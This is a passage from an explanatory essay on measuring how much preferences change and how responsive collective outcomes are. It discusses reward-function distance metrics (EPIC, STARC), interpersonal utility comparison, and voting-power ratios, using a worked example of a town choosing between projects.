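where E means an average, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then applies √((1 − ρ)/2) to the adjusted rewards, over a chosen collection of transitions.

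Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret, which is the reward a system loses, as measured by one reward function, when it follows the best policy for the other. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance, so regret shrinks to zero as the distance does. The limit can be very loose, because it also includes a factor that depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those the policies produce. With transitions chosen uniformly, this factor can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

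The EPIC formula also uses transitions that may be impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that an estimated reward function is inaccurate in situations unlike those it was trained on. It introduces DARD, a version of EPIC that uses knowledge of how the environment works to avoid many of the impossible transitions.

Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. Like EPIC, these put reward functions in a standard form, divide them by their size and measure the distance between them, but the standard form also removes differences that have no effect in the particular environment. The researchers also define regret more broadly, by comparing any two policies and dividing the loss by the gap between the best and worst possible results. They proved that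 the distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst such regret, so a large distance guarantees that some choice would go badly wrong.

The town's projects illustrate this kind of regret. After the top swap with the clinic and the buses nearly equal, a 90 percent chance of the buses, with the stadium otherwise, is as good as the clinic for certain under resident 5's new utilities. By the old utilities, that lottery is worth 0.81 and the clinic 1, so choosing the lottery loses 19 percent of the gap between best and worst. No other choice consistent with the new utilities loses more. If the clinic was far ahead before the swap, the worst choice is a 20 percent chance of the buses, with the stadium otherwise, which loses 96 percent. The scale-free distances of 0.08 and 0.71 are smaller than these losses but rank the two cases in the same order.

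Gleave and colleagues argued that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies can earn the same reward, so regret is zero. STARC metrics avoid this problem because they depend on the environment. When all policies tie under both reward functions, the distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC sometimes gives a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies the same way.

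"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" concludes that STARC metrics are essentially a complete answer to how to measure distance between reward functions. It proves that any two distances that give both an upper and a lower bound on regret are within constant factors of each other. Those factors can be large enough that the choice of distance changes which of two societies looks more responsive to influence. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

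### What later work found

EPIC and DARD need data on most of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid of 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. A system that can move only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them. They simulated rewards that differed only by shaping, so the adjusted values should have been identical. The standard deviation of EPIC's adjusted value was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. They propose a distance that relies more on the observed transitions. They also object that the STARC metrics with the best results require estimates of future reward from every state, which take a lot of computation in large environments.

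Skalse and colleagues ran into a related problem when they estimated distances by sampling. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward function and a shaped version of it had a true distance of 0 but an estimated distance of 0.90, on a scale that runs to 2. The estimate was probably too high because noise in either direction adds to a sum of absolute values. Sampling errors have the same effect when a pollster averages the sizes of many changes in opinion.

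A small distance doesn't always go with good results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot and revises it based on how the robot learns. On ten robot-arm tasks, the reward functions had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random ones. But closeness to the reference was almost uncorrelated with how well the robots did (−0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on another set). The limits on regret apply to the best policies or the worst choices, while a robot with limited training may learn more from a reward function that is further from the reference but easier to follow. A society may also react to a change in preferences in ways that have little to do with the worst mistake the change could cause.

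Other researchers have chosen weaker or simpler comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a range of measures, the weakest of which measures only the loss from taking the action that the estimated reward function rates best. This loss is 0.1 and 0.8 for the two top swaps in the town, and 0 for exchanging the park and the stadium, because the favourite stays the same.

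*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returns to rankings with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward function order pairs of possible courses of events. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree, Q the number on which they disagree, and X and Y the numbers tied only for the reward function and only for the person. This is a version of Kendall's coefficient that allows ties. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to avoid the cost of training policies.

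The coefficient also works for lotteries, which are probability distributions over courses of events. A ranking of lotteries contains information about strength of preference that a ranking of options lacks. Resident 5 prefers the buses to an even chance of the clinic or the stadium when the utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0, but prefers the gamble when they are 10, 2, 1 and 0. If a survey includes the gamble as a fifth option, the swap distance will reflect the loss of enthusiasm for the buses, which it missed before. A survey could therefore measure some changes in strength by asking people only to rank things.

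Estimating a real person's utilities also introduces error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimated people's rewards from their decisions in a pedestrian task and a highway task. When the researchers repeated the estimation on the same people, the two sets of rewards had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88. By the formula √((1 − ρ)/2), these correspond to distances of roughly 0.24 to 0.32 for people who had not changed. Part of that distance may come from differences that do not affect behaviour, such as shaping. Even so, estimates this noisy would make it very hard to detect a real change of 0.08, like the top swap when the clinic and the buses are nearly equal.

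### Ideal points

Some questions have answers that lie on a scale, such as how much the town should spend on buses each year. For these, a person's preferences can take the form of an ideal point, the policy they like best, with other policies becoming less attractive the further away they are. A common formula is

u(y) = −(y − x)²

where x is the ideal point and y is the policy. If resident 5's ideal goes from 20 million to 26 million, the preference change is 6 million. This is simple to measure, because a survey need only ask for one number, and the change is in the same unit as the council's spending.

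An ideal point can represent a whole set of preferences only under strong assumptions. The preferences must have a single peak. A resident who thinks a bus service is worth having only if it is excellent might violate this by wanting to spend either 40 million or nothing, and liking 20 million least. Preferences must also be symmetric, because the formula treats spending 5 million too much as exactly as bad as spending 5 million too little. Finally, everyone must see the options in the same order along the scale, which is natural for amounts of money but not for different projects.

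No such order fits the town's four projects through all four changes. When preferences have a single peak, a person's least-liked option must be at one end of the line. All residents ranked the stadium last at the start, all ranked the park last after the shared swap, and resident 5 ranked the clinic last after the reversal. A line has only two ends, so at least one of these rankings can't fit.

The unit of the scale matters too. Going from 20 to 26 million is the same change in money as going from 60 to 66 million, but three times as large in percentage terms. The two changes can also have very different effects on a person's preferences between the policies under discussion. Suppose the council is considering only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 million. With the formula above, the scale-free distance is 0.39 for the resident who went from 20 to 26 million, but only 0.01 for the one who went from 60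 to 66 million, because that resident still wants the council to spend as much as it can.

Ideal points can also miss changes in preferences, because they record what a person wants but not how much they care about it. If resident 5 still thinks 20 million is the right amount but no longer minds when the council spends a different amount, the change in ideal point is zero.

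## Comparing changes between people

A distance between utility vectors measures how far one resident's preferences have moved. A figure for the whole town must also combine the residents' changes, and the arbitrary scale of each person's utilities gets in the way. The argument goes as follows:

1. The size of a population's change combines the sizes of its members' changes.
2. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, both before and after the change, leaves that person's preferences the same at both times.
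3. A meaningful total can't depend on a choice of numbers that makes no difference to anyone's preferences.
4. The sum of people's utility distances does depend on such a choice, so it means nothing without a further assumption that links their scales.

Suppose resident 1 loses enthusiasm for the buses one year, going from (10, 9, 1, 0) to (10, 2, 1, 0). The next year resident 3, who prefers the buses, loses enthusiasm for the clinic, going from (9, 10, 1, 0) to (6, 10, 1, 0). The sum of differences is 7 in the first year and 3 in the second. Multiplying all of resident 3's utilities by ten raises the second year's change to 30. If the council changed its spending by the same amount in both years, the town had more influence in the second year with the original utilities, but more in the first year after the rescaling.

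This rules out sums but not every way of combining changes. Suppose residents 1 and 3 change by 2 and 3 in one year, and by 1 and 5 in another. The products of their changes are 6 and 5. If resident 3's scale is ten times larger, the products are 60 and 50, so the first year's change is still larger. But the product is zero whenever anyone's preferences stay the same. Of the town's four changes, only the shared swap would have a size above zero.

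### What has to be comparable

Economists distinguish several levels of comparability, or ways in which people's utility scales could be linked. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) builds on work by Amartya Sen and defines each level by the changes of scale that make no difference. According to *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002), a comparison between people is meaningful at a given level only if it stays true under every change of scale that the level allows.

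| Level | Changes of scale that make no difference | What one can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | Any that keep each person's order | Nothing |
| Cardinal, not comparable | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Nothing |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any that keep the order, if everyone's utilities change by the same rule | Who is better off |
| Cardinal, comparable units | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Who gains or loses more |
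| Cardinal, fully comparable | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Both |

The levels come from the study of rules for turning individual preferences into a collective ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in his impossibility theorem that no such rule can meet a few modest conditions if it uses no information that compares people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that economists had treated comparable utilities as the way around this result for over 25 years.

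Adding up utility distances requires comparable units. Knowing who is better off is not enough. Suppose resident 1's utility rises from 1 to 4 and resident 3's from 6 to 8, so resident 1 gains more. Squaring everyone's utilities keeps all four levels in the same order, but resident 1 now gains 15 and resident 3 gains 28. Knowing who is better off is also unnecessary. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding up utilities requires everyone's to be in the same unit, but it doesn't matter where each person's zero is.

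If the distance compares gaps between options, the constants can differ from person to person, and even between the two dates. Resident 1's gap between the clinic and the buses grew from 1 to 8, a change of 7 whatever constants one adds to the earlier and later utilities.

Comparisons of levels do supply a unit if each person's utilities already measure strength of preference. Harsanyi points out that in this case, anyone who can compare levels between people can compare gains too. Suppose that resident 1 is exactly as well off with the clinic as resident 3 is with the buses, and that the two are equally well off with the stadium. Then resident 1's gap between clinic and stadium equals resident 3's gap between buses and stadium, which fixes the conversion rate between their scales.

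### Whether anyone can make the comparison

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that introspection shows us only our own minds, so that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Arrow based his theorem on a similar view. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which argues against Robbins, most economists came to accept his position.

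As two people get to know each other, they increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger. Narens and Luce (1983) suspect that this agreement is the main reason people believe that the strength of preferences can be compared between people. They argue that it is probably a bad reason, because friends who had settled on the same convention for resolving disputes would agree just as often.

Harsanyi thinks the sceptics exaggerate. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most. Such judgements can be wrong, especially about people from a very different background, but that doesn't make them meaningless. He accepts that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves.

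Some comparisons are hard to deny. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who donates 5 dollars towards a mosquito net. The child who gets the net gains far more than the man loses. They conclude that any theory of well-being that denies all such facts is implausible. But being sure of extreme cases doesn't settle the much finer comparisons that a measure of preference change needs, such as whether resident 1's loss of enthusiasm for the buses was larger than resident 3's for the clinic.

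List agrees with the sceptics that evidence about people's behaviour fits many ways of assigning utilities that disagree about who gains more, but he denies that comparison is therefore impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that the evidence about how people speak fits several incompatible translations of their language, yet translators manage because long-standing conventions settle which one to use. List suggests settling comparisons of utility either by giving moral significance to certain states or by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable.

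### Rankings need the same assumption

Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, point out that adding up any distance over individuals already assumes that one can compare changes of preference between people. This applies even to the swap distance between rankings, which is a count and has no scale to multiply. They think this assumption deserves the same reservations as comparing utilities.

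We can count the pairs that resident 5 reversed, but Kemeny's conditions don't support the further claim that an exchange by resident 5 is as large a change as an exchange by resident 1. Each condition concerns the rankings of a single person. If we halved all of resident 5's distances, they would still meet every condition except normalisation, which only sets the unit. The reversal's total would fall from 6 to 3 and the shared swap's from 5 to 4.5, making the shared swap the larger change for the town.

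If a resident's four projects have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from top to bottom, the footrule distance between the old and new rankings is the sum of the absolute differences between each project's old and new utilities. Adding up residents' footrule distances therefore means assuming that one place in the ranking is worth the same to everyone. Greaves and Lederman suggest a theory of this kind as one possible basis for comparisons between people. Under it, the gap between two options for one person equals the gap between two options for another if the same number of places separates each pair.

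In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman rejected comparisons based on counting places in a ranking. The number of options above or below a given one depends on how we divide things into options, and there is no single right way to do that. If gambles count as options, there are infinitely many above and below. The town ran into this problem when it split the stadium into three sites, which tripled the measured size of one resident's change of mind. If residents of two towns had the same opinions but ranked different lists, one place would be worth a different amount in each town.

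### Putting everyone on one scale

One can compare people's utilities by first converting them to a standard scale. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then add up the utilities to rank the options. They prove that this is the only rule that meets weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main weakening lets the collective ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Karni and Weymark (2024) list six earlier derivations of the rule from sets of conditions and add their own.

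Applying the rule to preference change makes the total independent of anyone's arbitrary scale by assuming that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size for everyone. As with the scale-free distance, someone who needs the clinic to stay alive then counts the same as someone who finds it only slightly better than the other projects.

Other standard forms also treat everyone alike, but they can give different answers about who changed more. Suppose A and B rate the clinic, buses, park and stadium. A stops liking the park, going from (1, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0). B comes to like the buses, going from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.8, 0, 0). The table gives the sum of differences under three standard forms.

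| Standard form | A's change | B's change |
|---|---|---|
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Worst option 0, all utilities sum to 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Mean 0, length 1 | 1.58 | 1.35 |

When utilities must sum to 1, each person has a fixed number of points to divide between the projects. A divides them equally between three projects, then between two, going from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). B starts with every point on the clinic and ends with (0.56, 0.44, 0, 0). B's figure for the clinic falls by 0.44, which makes B's change larger than A's, even though B still likes the clinic best and the stadium least.

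The choice between these forms determines who counts as having changed more. If A's and B's changes each added 1 million to spending, the council was more sensitive to B under the first form, so A changed more. Under the second form, it was more sensitive to A, so B changed more. Both results hold however A's and B's utilities are scaled, so showing that a total doesn't depend on arbitrary scales isn't enough to justify it.

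The list of options also matters. Suppose the survey adds a concert hall, which A values at 5 throughout and B at 0. With A's best option set to 1, the concert hall scores 1 and the clinic 0.2, so A's change of mind about the park shrinks from 1 to 0.2. B's change is still 0.8. A now appears to have changed less than B because of an option that neither changed their mind about.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* surveys ways of normalising utilities and notes that every method in a broad class either has this dependence on other options or makes one person a dictator. None of these methods is immune to lying, so residents could gain weight by misreporting their utilities. Dhillon and Mertens accept the dependence and quote an argument that it has to exist, because we can only tell that one person prefers a clinic to buses more strongly than another does by looking at how each compares the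 two with other options.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends giving everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". For a fixed list of options, equal variance amounts to the form with mean 0 and length 1, which Durand and colleagues used for their distance but warned against using to compare people. The two positions are compatible, because the argument for equal variance is about fairness and the warning was about whether the numbers show who cares more.

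Hausman argued for the scale from 0 to 1 without appealing to fairness, as part of a criticism of the theory that a person's welfare consists in how far their preferences are satisfied. If utility only indicates where an outcome lies in a person's ranking, then two people who get their worst outcomes have no preferences satisfied at all, so they must be equally badly off. Likewise, two people who get their best outcomes must be equally well off. Saying that one person's worst outcome is lower than another's requires some other notion of welfare. The argument works only if each person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit, because without limits every outcome is infinitely far from the top and the bottom.

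Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not only the projects on a survey. Oddly, this means that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off. Also, if A thought of a new outcome twice as far above the worst outcome as the old best one, all of A's other utilities would halve, and A would seem to have changed their mind about the clinic.

Hausman concluded that comparisons on a scale that treats everyone's gap between best and worst as equal clash so badly with moral judgement that welfare can't be preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on his paper, replies that his arguments for the scale fail. She also objects to his premise that a conception of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because the same premise would undermine other plausible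 conceptions. Someone who only wants to measure preference change can set aside what welfare is, but they still need Hausman's arguments for the scale to succeed, or some other reason to treat the gaps as equal.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons from psychology. He writes the utility of person i in situation A as

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ stands for the resources that the person has in that situation and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes, which come from genes, education and experience. V represents the psychological laws that turn characteristics into utilities, so it is the same for everyone. We know little about V and have to rely on personal estimates of it.

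Other writers use extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. These can supply a common unit for the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose an observer prefers an even chance of being resident 1 or resident 3 in a town with the clinic to an even chance of being either of them in a town with the buses. The observer imagines having the preferences of each resident in turn. Expected utility theory then implies that, according to the observer, resident 1 prefers the clinic more strongly than resident 3 prefers the buses.

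This settles the matter only if observers agree. Harsanyi thought they would once they took into account the causes of each person's tastes. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academia than a banker who loves money, and Neil would rather be the banker. Telling them how the academic and the banker acquired their tastes gives neither a reason to change their mind.

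If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of doing so fails. The choices are:

- Let extended preferences differ freely, and follow them whenever everyone agrees. Suppose that residents 1 and 2 each prefer the clinic to the buses for themselves. But everyone would rather be resident 1 with the buses than resident 2 with the clinic, and would also rather be resident 2 with the buses than resident 1 with the clinic. Resident 1 with the clinic is then better off than resident 1 with the buses, who is better off than resident 2 with the clinic, who is better off than resident 2 with the buses, who is better off than resident 1 with the clinic. To break this circle, one must overrule somebody's preference about their own life.
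- Require people to respect each other's preferences about their own lives, and compare two people only when nobody disagrees. In a country of millions there is almost always a dissenter, so nearly all comparisons disappear.
- Define rationality so that all rational people have the same extended preferences. What resident 1 would rationally want then depends on what everyone else wants. The account is also circular, because it defines what is better by rational preference and rational preference by what is better.

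The objection applies to extended preferences as a foundation for facts about welfare. A researcher could still use one observer's judgements to put the residents on a common scale, and report whose judgements they were. Olga and Neil would produce different scales, which could lead to different conclusions about the town's influence.

Greaves and Lederman also mention the view that strength of preference is a basic fact, not derived from anything else. People do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. As they note, few have explored this view, and it offers no way to measure the strength.

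### Willingness to pay

Money is an observable common unit. Suppose a researcher asks residents what they would pay to have the clinic instead of the buses. Resident 1, who is rich, used to say 500 dollars and now says 1,000. Resident 2, who is poor, used to say 20 and now says 100. Resident 1's answer rose by 500 dollars and resident 2's by 80. If an extra dollar matters ten times as much to resident 2, then resident 2's change is worth 800 of resident 1's dollars and is the larger change.

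Greaves and Lederman make this objection to a common test in economics, which approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains. They argue that the test amounts to assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, whatever their wealth, and they call this assumption highly implausible.

Income can also change when preferences don't. If resident 2's pay doubled, they might offer 200 dollars for the clinic instead of 100 while ranking the projects, and gambles between them, as before. A researcher comparing these offers would record a change in preferences when only resident 2's income had changed.

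Measuring changes in dollars can greatly affect the results of a study of influence. Suppose a council adds a fixed amount to the clinic's budget for every extra dollar that any resident is willing to pay. A study using the dollar measure would find the council equally responsive to both residents, and so would miss that it favours the rich. Resident 1's change raised the budget about six times as much as resident 2's, even though resident 2 may have had the larger change of mind.

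One advantage of willingness to pay over standard forms is that adding a concert hall to the survey needn't alter what anyone would pay to get the clinic instead of the buses. Willingness to pay may work well enough among people with similar incomes, or if the researcher adjusts for income. That adjustment requires judging how much more a dollar matters to poorer people, which is an interpersonal comparison.

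### Equal weight as a convention

Robbins supported treating people as equals, but he wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equality "comes from outside" economics and that its justification is "more ethical than scientific" (quoted in Hammond, 1991, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*). He also described his attitude to politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and called most political calculations that don't treat people as equal "morally revolting", according to an article in Mises Wire. On this view, counting everyone's change equally is a decision about how to treat people, not a claim about what goes on in their minds.

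A researcher can count each swap of two neighbouring projects in a resident's ranking as 1, whoever the resident is, because the town's vote counts each resident's ranking once. This doesn't require believing that all residents care equally, just as supporting one person, one vote doesn't require believing that all voters do. The total number of swaps then measures how much the rankings used in the vote changed, which is what matters if the question is how closely the result follows them.

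The convention still requires a choice of what everyone has an equal amount of. All three standard forms for A and B treated people equally, but they differed on which change was larger. The swap and footrule distances also give everyone equal weight, but they differ on whether the reversal is larger than the shared swap.

The equal-weight convention can also determine whether some people appear to have more influence than others. Gilens estimates slopes of 0.31 for poorer Americans and 0.49 for richer ones, treating a percentage point of support as the same amount of preference in both groups. If a typical change of mind were half as strong among the poorer group, their slope per unit of strength would be 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the richer group, and policy would look more responsive to the poor. If it were twice as strong, their slope would be about 0.16, and the inequality would look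 much worse. The convention is reasonable, since citizens are supposed to have an equal say however strongly they feel. But a researcher who relies on it has shown only that support from the two groups counts unequally, and has not compared how strongly they felt.

### Larger for someone and smaller for nobody

Eckert and Lane avoid comparing one person's change with another's. Given two changes from the same profile, they call one larger if it is larger for at least one person and smaller for nobody. They introduced this dominance order to prove a theorem about voting rules, but it can also be used to compare changes in preference. The table gives the swap distance for each resident in the four changes.

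| Change | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Resident 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shared swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trade | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reversal, the shared swap and the trade are all larger than the top swap, and the shared swap is larger than the trade. The order doesn't rank the reversal against the shared swap or the trade, because resident 5 changed more in the reversal and other residents changed less. These results don't depend on anyone's unit. They stay the same if we halve resident 5's distances or take the square root of everyone's.

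This is enough to conclude firmly that the town's ranking was more sensitive to preferences in the top swap than in the reversal, which had the same result. Someone who rejects every interpersonal comparison can accept that, but they can't say how many times more sensitive the ranking was, because the dominance order doesn't assign sizes to the changes in preferences.

The order still depends on how one measures each person's change. Under the top-difference distance, resident 5 changes less in the shared swap (2) than in the top swap (8), while the other four residents change more, so the order no longer ranks the two swaps. It also no longer ranks the shared swap above the trade. The only rankings that remain are those of the reversal and the trade above the top swap.

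In a large population, the dominance order can almost never rank two possible futures. Suppose everyone changes by different amounts in the two futures, and each person is equally likely to change more in either, independently of the others. With five people, the chance that all of them change more in the same future is 1 in 16. With twenty people, it is about 1 in 500,000. The order also requires data on the same individuals, so most opinion polls can't be used for it.

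### Comparing a person with their earlier self

Even when only one person changes, a utility distance requires a comparison between people, if we treat that person before and after the change as two people. Suppose that resident 5's utilities were (10, 5, 0, 0), so that resident 5 was indifferent between the buses and an even chance of the clinic or the stadium. Surveys after the change show that resident 5 is now indifferent between the buses and a 25 percent chance of the clinic, with the stadium otherwise. The new utilities could be (10, 2.5, 0, 0), which would mean that resident 5 likes the buses less and the sum of differences is 2.5. They could also be (20, 5, 0, 0), which would mean that resident 5 likes the clinic more and the sum is 10. The second vector is twice the first, so both imply the same choices between gambles on the projects.

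The same difficulty arises when people decide how to live. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew considers someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child and expects parenthood to change their values. He suggests treating that person as a collective of selves with different values. Greaves and Lederman mention a similar approach, which treats a person as a different individual once their preferences change. Any method for comparing the well-being of two people would then also compare one person's well-being at two times, but it would face the same objections.

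To compare utilities before and after the change, a researcher needs outcomes whose utilities stayed the same. Suppose that the stadium had a utility of 0 and a year of free rent had a utility of 10 both before and after, and that resident 5 used to find free rent as good as the clinic. If resident 5 still does, the clinic is worth 10 and only the buses have changed. If resident 5 now finds free rent only as good as an even chance of the clinic or the stadium, the clinic is worth 20. The researcher has to assume that resident 5's feelings about rent and the stadium stayed the same, and a large pay rise would be enough to make that assumption false.

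Rankings have an advantage for comparing changes between people because counting the pairs that changed order requires no common scale. For example, a researcher can check whether resident 5 ranked the clinic above the buses last year and whether they do now. The researcher makes an assumption only when treating one reversed pair as equal to another, such as a swap at the top of the list this year and a swap at the bottom next year.

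## Influence as a ratio of two changes

The responsiveness ratio is the size of a change in the outcome divided by the size of the preference change that caused it. Napel and Widgrén built their account of voting power on this idea.

Napel and Widgrén proposed the ratio after criticising the strategic power index of Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, which treats players as powerful if outcomes tend to be close to what they want. They argue that this measures success, which can come from luck. In their example, a group of boys votes each afternoon on what its leader proposes to do. The leader's little brother has no vote, but he often likes the same things as the leader, so his index is higher than that of the boys who vote.

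Napel and Widgrén compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which would have occurred if the player had acted differently or wanted something else. They ask whether the player could have changed the outcome, and whether it would have moved as far as the player's preference did and in the same direction. Restricting the comparison to slight changes of preference "requires some metric on preferences" to determine which changes are slight. They use ideal points, for which the natural metric is the distance between the old position and the new one.

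### The median voter

Suppose three voters set a yearly bus budget by majority vote, and their ideal budgets are 10, 20 and 30 million. The outcome is 20 million, the median ideal point, because at least two of the three voters prefer it to any given alternative. If the middle voter comes to want 21 million, the budget rises to 21 million, and the ratio of the change in the budget to the change in the voter's ideal is 1. If the voter who wants 10 million comes to want 11 million, the budget stays at 20 million and the ratio is 0.

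In general, let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the three ideal points, with λ₂ no higher than λ₃, and let x* be the outcome. Voter 1's power is the derivative of the outcome with respect to voter 1's ideal point:

∂x*/∂λ₁ = 1 if λ₂ < λ₁ < λ₃

∂x*/∂λ₁ = 0 if λ₁ < λ₂ or λ₁ > λ₃

Ideal points suit the ratio because the preference and the outcome are both amounts of money, so the unit cancels. A ratio of 1 means that the budget moved as far as the voter wished, and 0.5 means that it moved half as far. If the preference change were counted in exchanged projects and the outcome measured in money, the ratio would be in millions per exchange, and no particular value would mean that the voter got exactly the change they wanted.

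*Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2018) uses the same ratio to measure how well an election represents each voter's opinion. It proves that the slopes of all voters in a large electorate add up to 1, as long as the outcome responds smoothly and shifts by the same amount as the voters whenever they all shift equally. Voting rules then differ only in how they divide this total. Under the median rule, one voter has all of it. If the three voters adopted the average of their ideal budgets instead, each would have a slope of 1/3.

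*Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2020) also found that the median has a unique role, by measuring how sensitive majority-minority divisions are to changes in voters' behaviour. Influence can be even more concentrated in a council of nations. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) models a council in which each representative shares the ideal point of their constituency's median voter. A small shift by the median voter in the pivotal representative's constituency then moves the decision by the same amount, while a small shift by any other voter has no effect.

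### One offer to five voters

In Napel and Widgrén's other example, an agenda setter makes a single proposal that five voters accept or reject. It needs four votes, and if it fails, the policy stays at zero. Suppose the setter wants a bus budget of 30 million and the voters want 4, 10, 16, 25 and 35 million. The setter can lose only one vote, so the voter with the second-lowest ideal point, 10 million, is pivotal. That voter will accept any budget up to 20 million, because 20 is as far from 10 as zero is. The setter proposes 20 million, the closest budget to 30 million that will pass.

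If the setter came to want 31 million, the proposal would still be 20 million, so the setter's slope is 0. If the pivotal voter came to want 11 million, the setter could propose 22 million, so that voter's slope is 2. If the pivotal voter wanted more than 15 million, the setter would get the full 30 million, so the setter's slope would be 1 and the voter's would be 0.

The pivotal voter can do badly even when the slope is 2. The budget was 10 million above the voter's ideal and is now 11 million above it, and the voter finds both budgets exactly as bad as having no buses at all. A ratio above 1 means only that the outcome moved further than the voter's ideal did.

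Napel and Widgrén then calculate how much power each player has before anyone knows the ideal points. They assume that the setter's and the voters' ideal points are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and they average the slopes. The setter gets exactly what they want in 62.5 percent of cases, so the setter's average slope is 0.625. In the other 37.5 percent, the pivotal voter has a slope of 2, which gives the pivotal position an average of 0.75. Each of the five voters is equally likely to hold that position, so each has 0.15. The setter has more than four times as much influence as any one voter, but less than the five voters together.

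Whether the setter has more influence than the five voters together depends on whether we measure changes in millions or in percent, and neither unit is obviously wrong for a budget. When the pivotal voter's ideal point rises from 10 to 11 million, the budget rises from 20 to 22 million. Both changes are 10 percent, so the slope is 1 in percent, instead of 2 in millions. Measuring in percent lowers the average for the pivotal position to 0.375 and leaves the setter's average at 0.625, so the setter then has more influence than the voters together.

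The sum of the slopes also depends on the unit. The average slopes for the setter and the pivotal position add up to 1.375 in millions and to 1 in percent. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that their rule about the sum applies only under a metric where shifting everyone by some amount shifts the outcome by the same amount. In the setter's game, raising everyone's ideal point by 10 percent always raises the budget by 10 percent, but raising everyone's by a million can raise it by 2 million.

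Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler objected to using preferences to measure power. They argued that power is a general ability, like being soluble or flammable, so a measure of it should ignore what people want. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that some salts are more soluble than others, and that measuring power likewise means finding how much of it someone has. They add that the outcomes a person can bring about depend on what other people want and expect. For example, the setter who wants 30 million can pass a budget of at most 20 million if the pivotal voter wants 10 million, but up to 40 million if the pivotal voter wants 20 million.

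### Several issues at once

With more than one issue, a small change in preference can go in many directions, and the ratio can differ from one direction to another. Suppose the council has exactly 40 million to spend on buses and a clinic, and chooses the affordable split closest to what one resident wants.

| Change in the resident's wishes | Change in spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million more for buses | 0.5 million more for buses, 0.5 million less for the clinic | 0.5 |
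| 1 million more for each | None | 0 |
| 1 million more for buses, 1 million less for the clinic | The same as the change in wishes | 1 |

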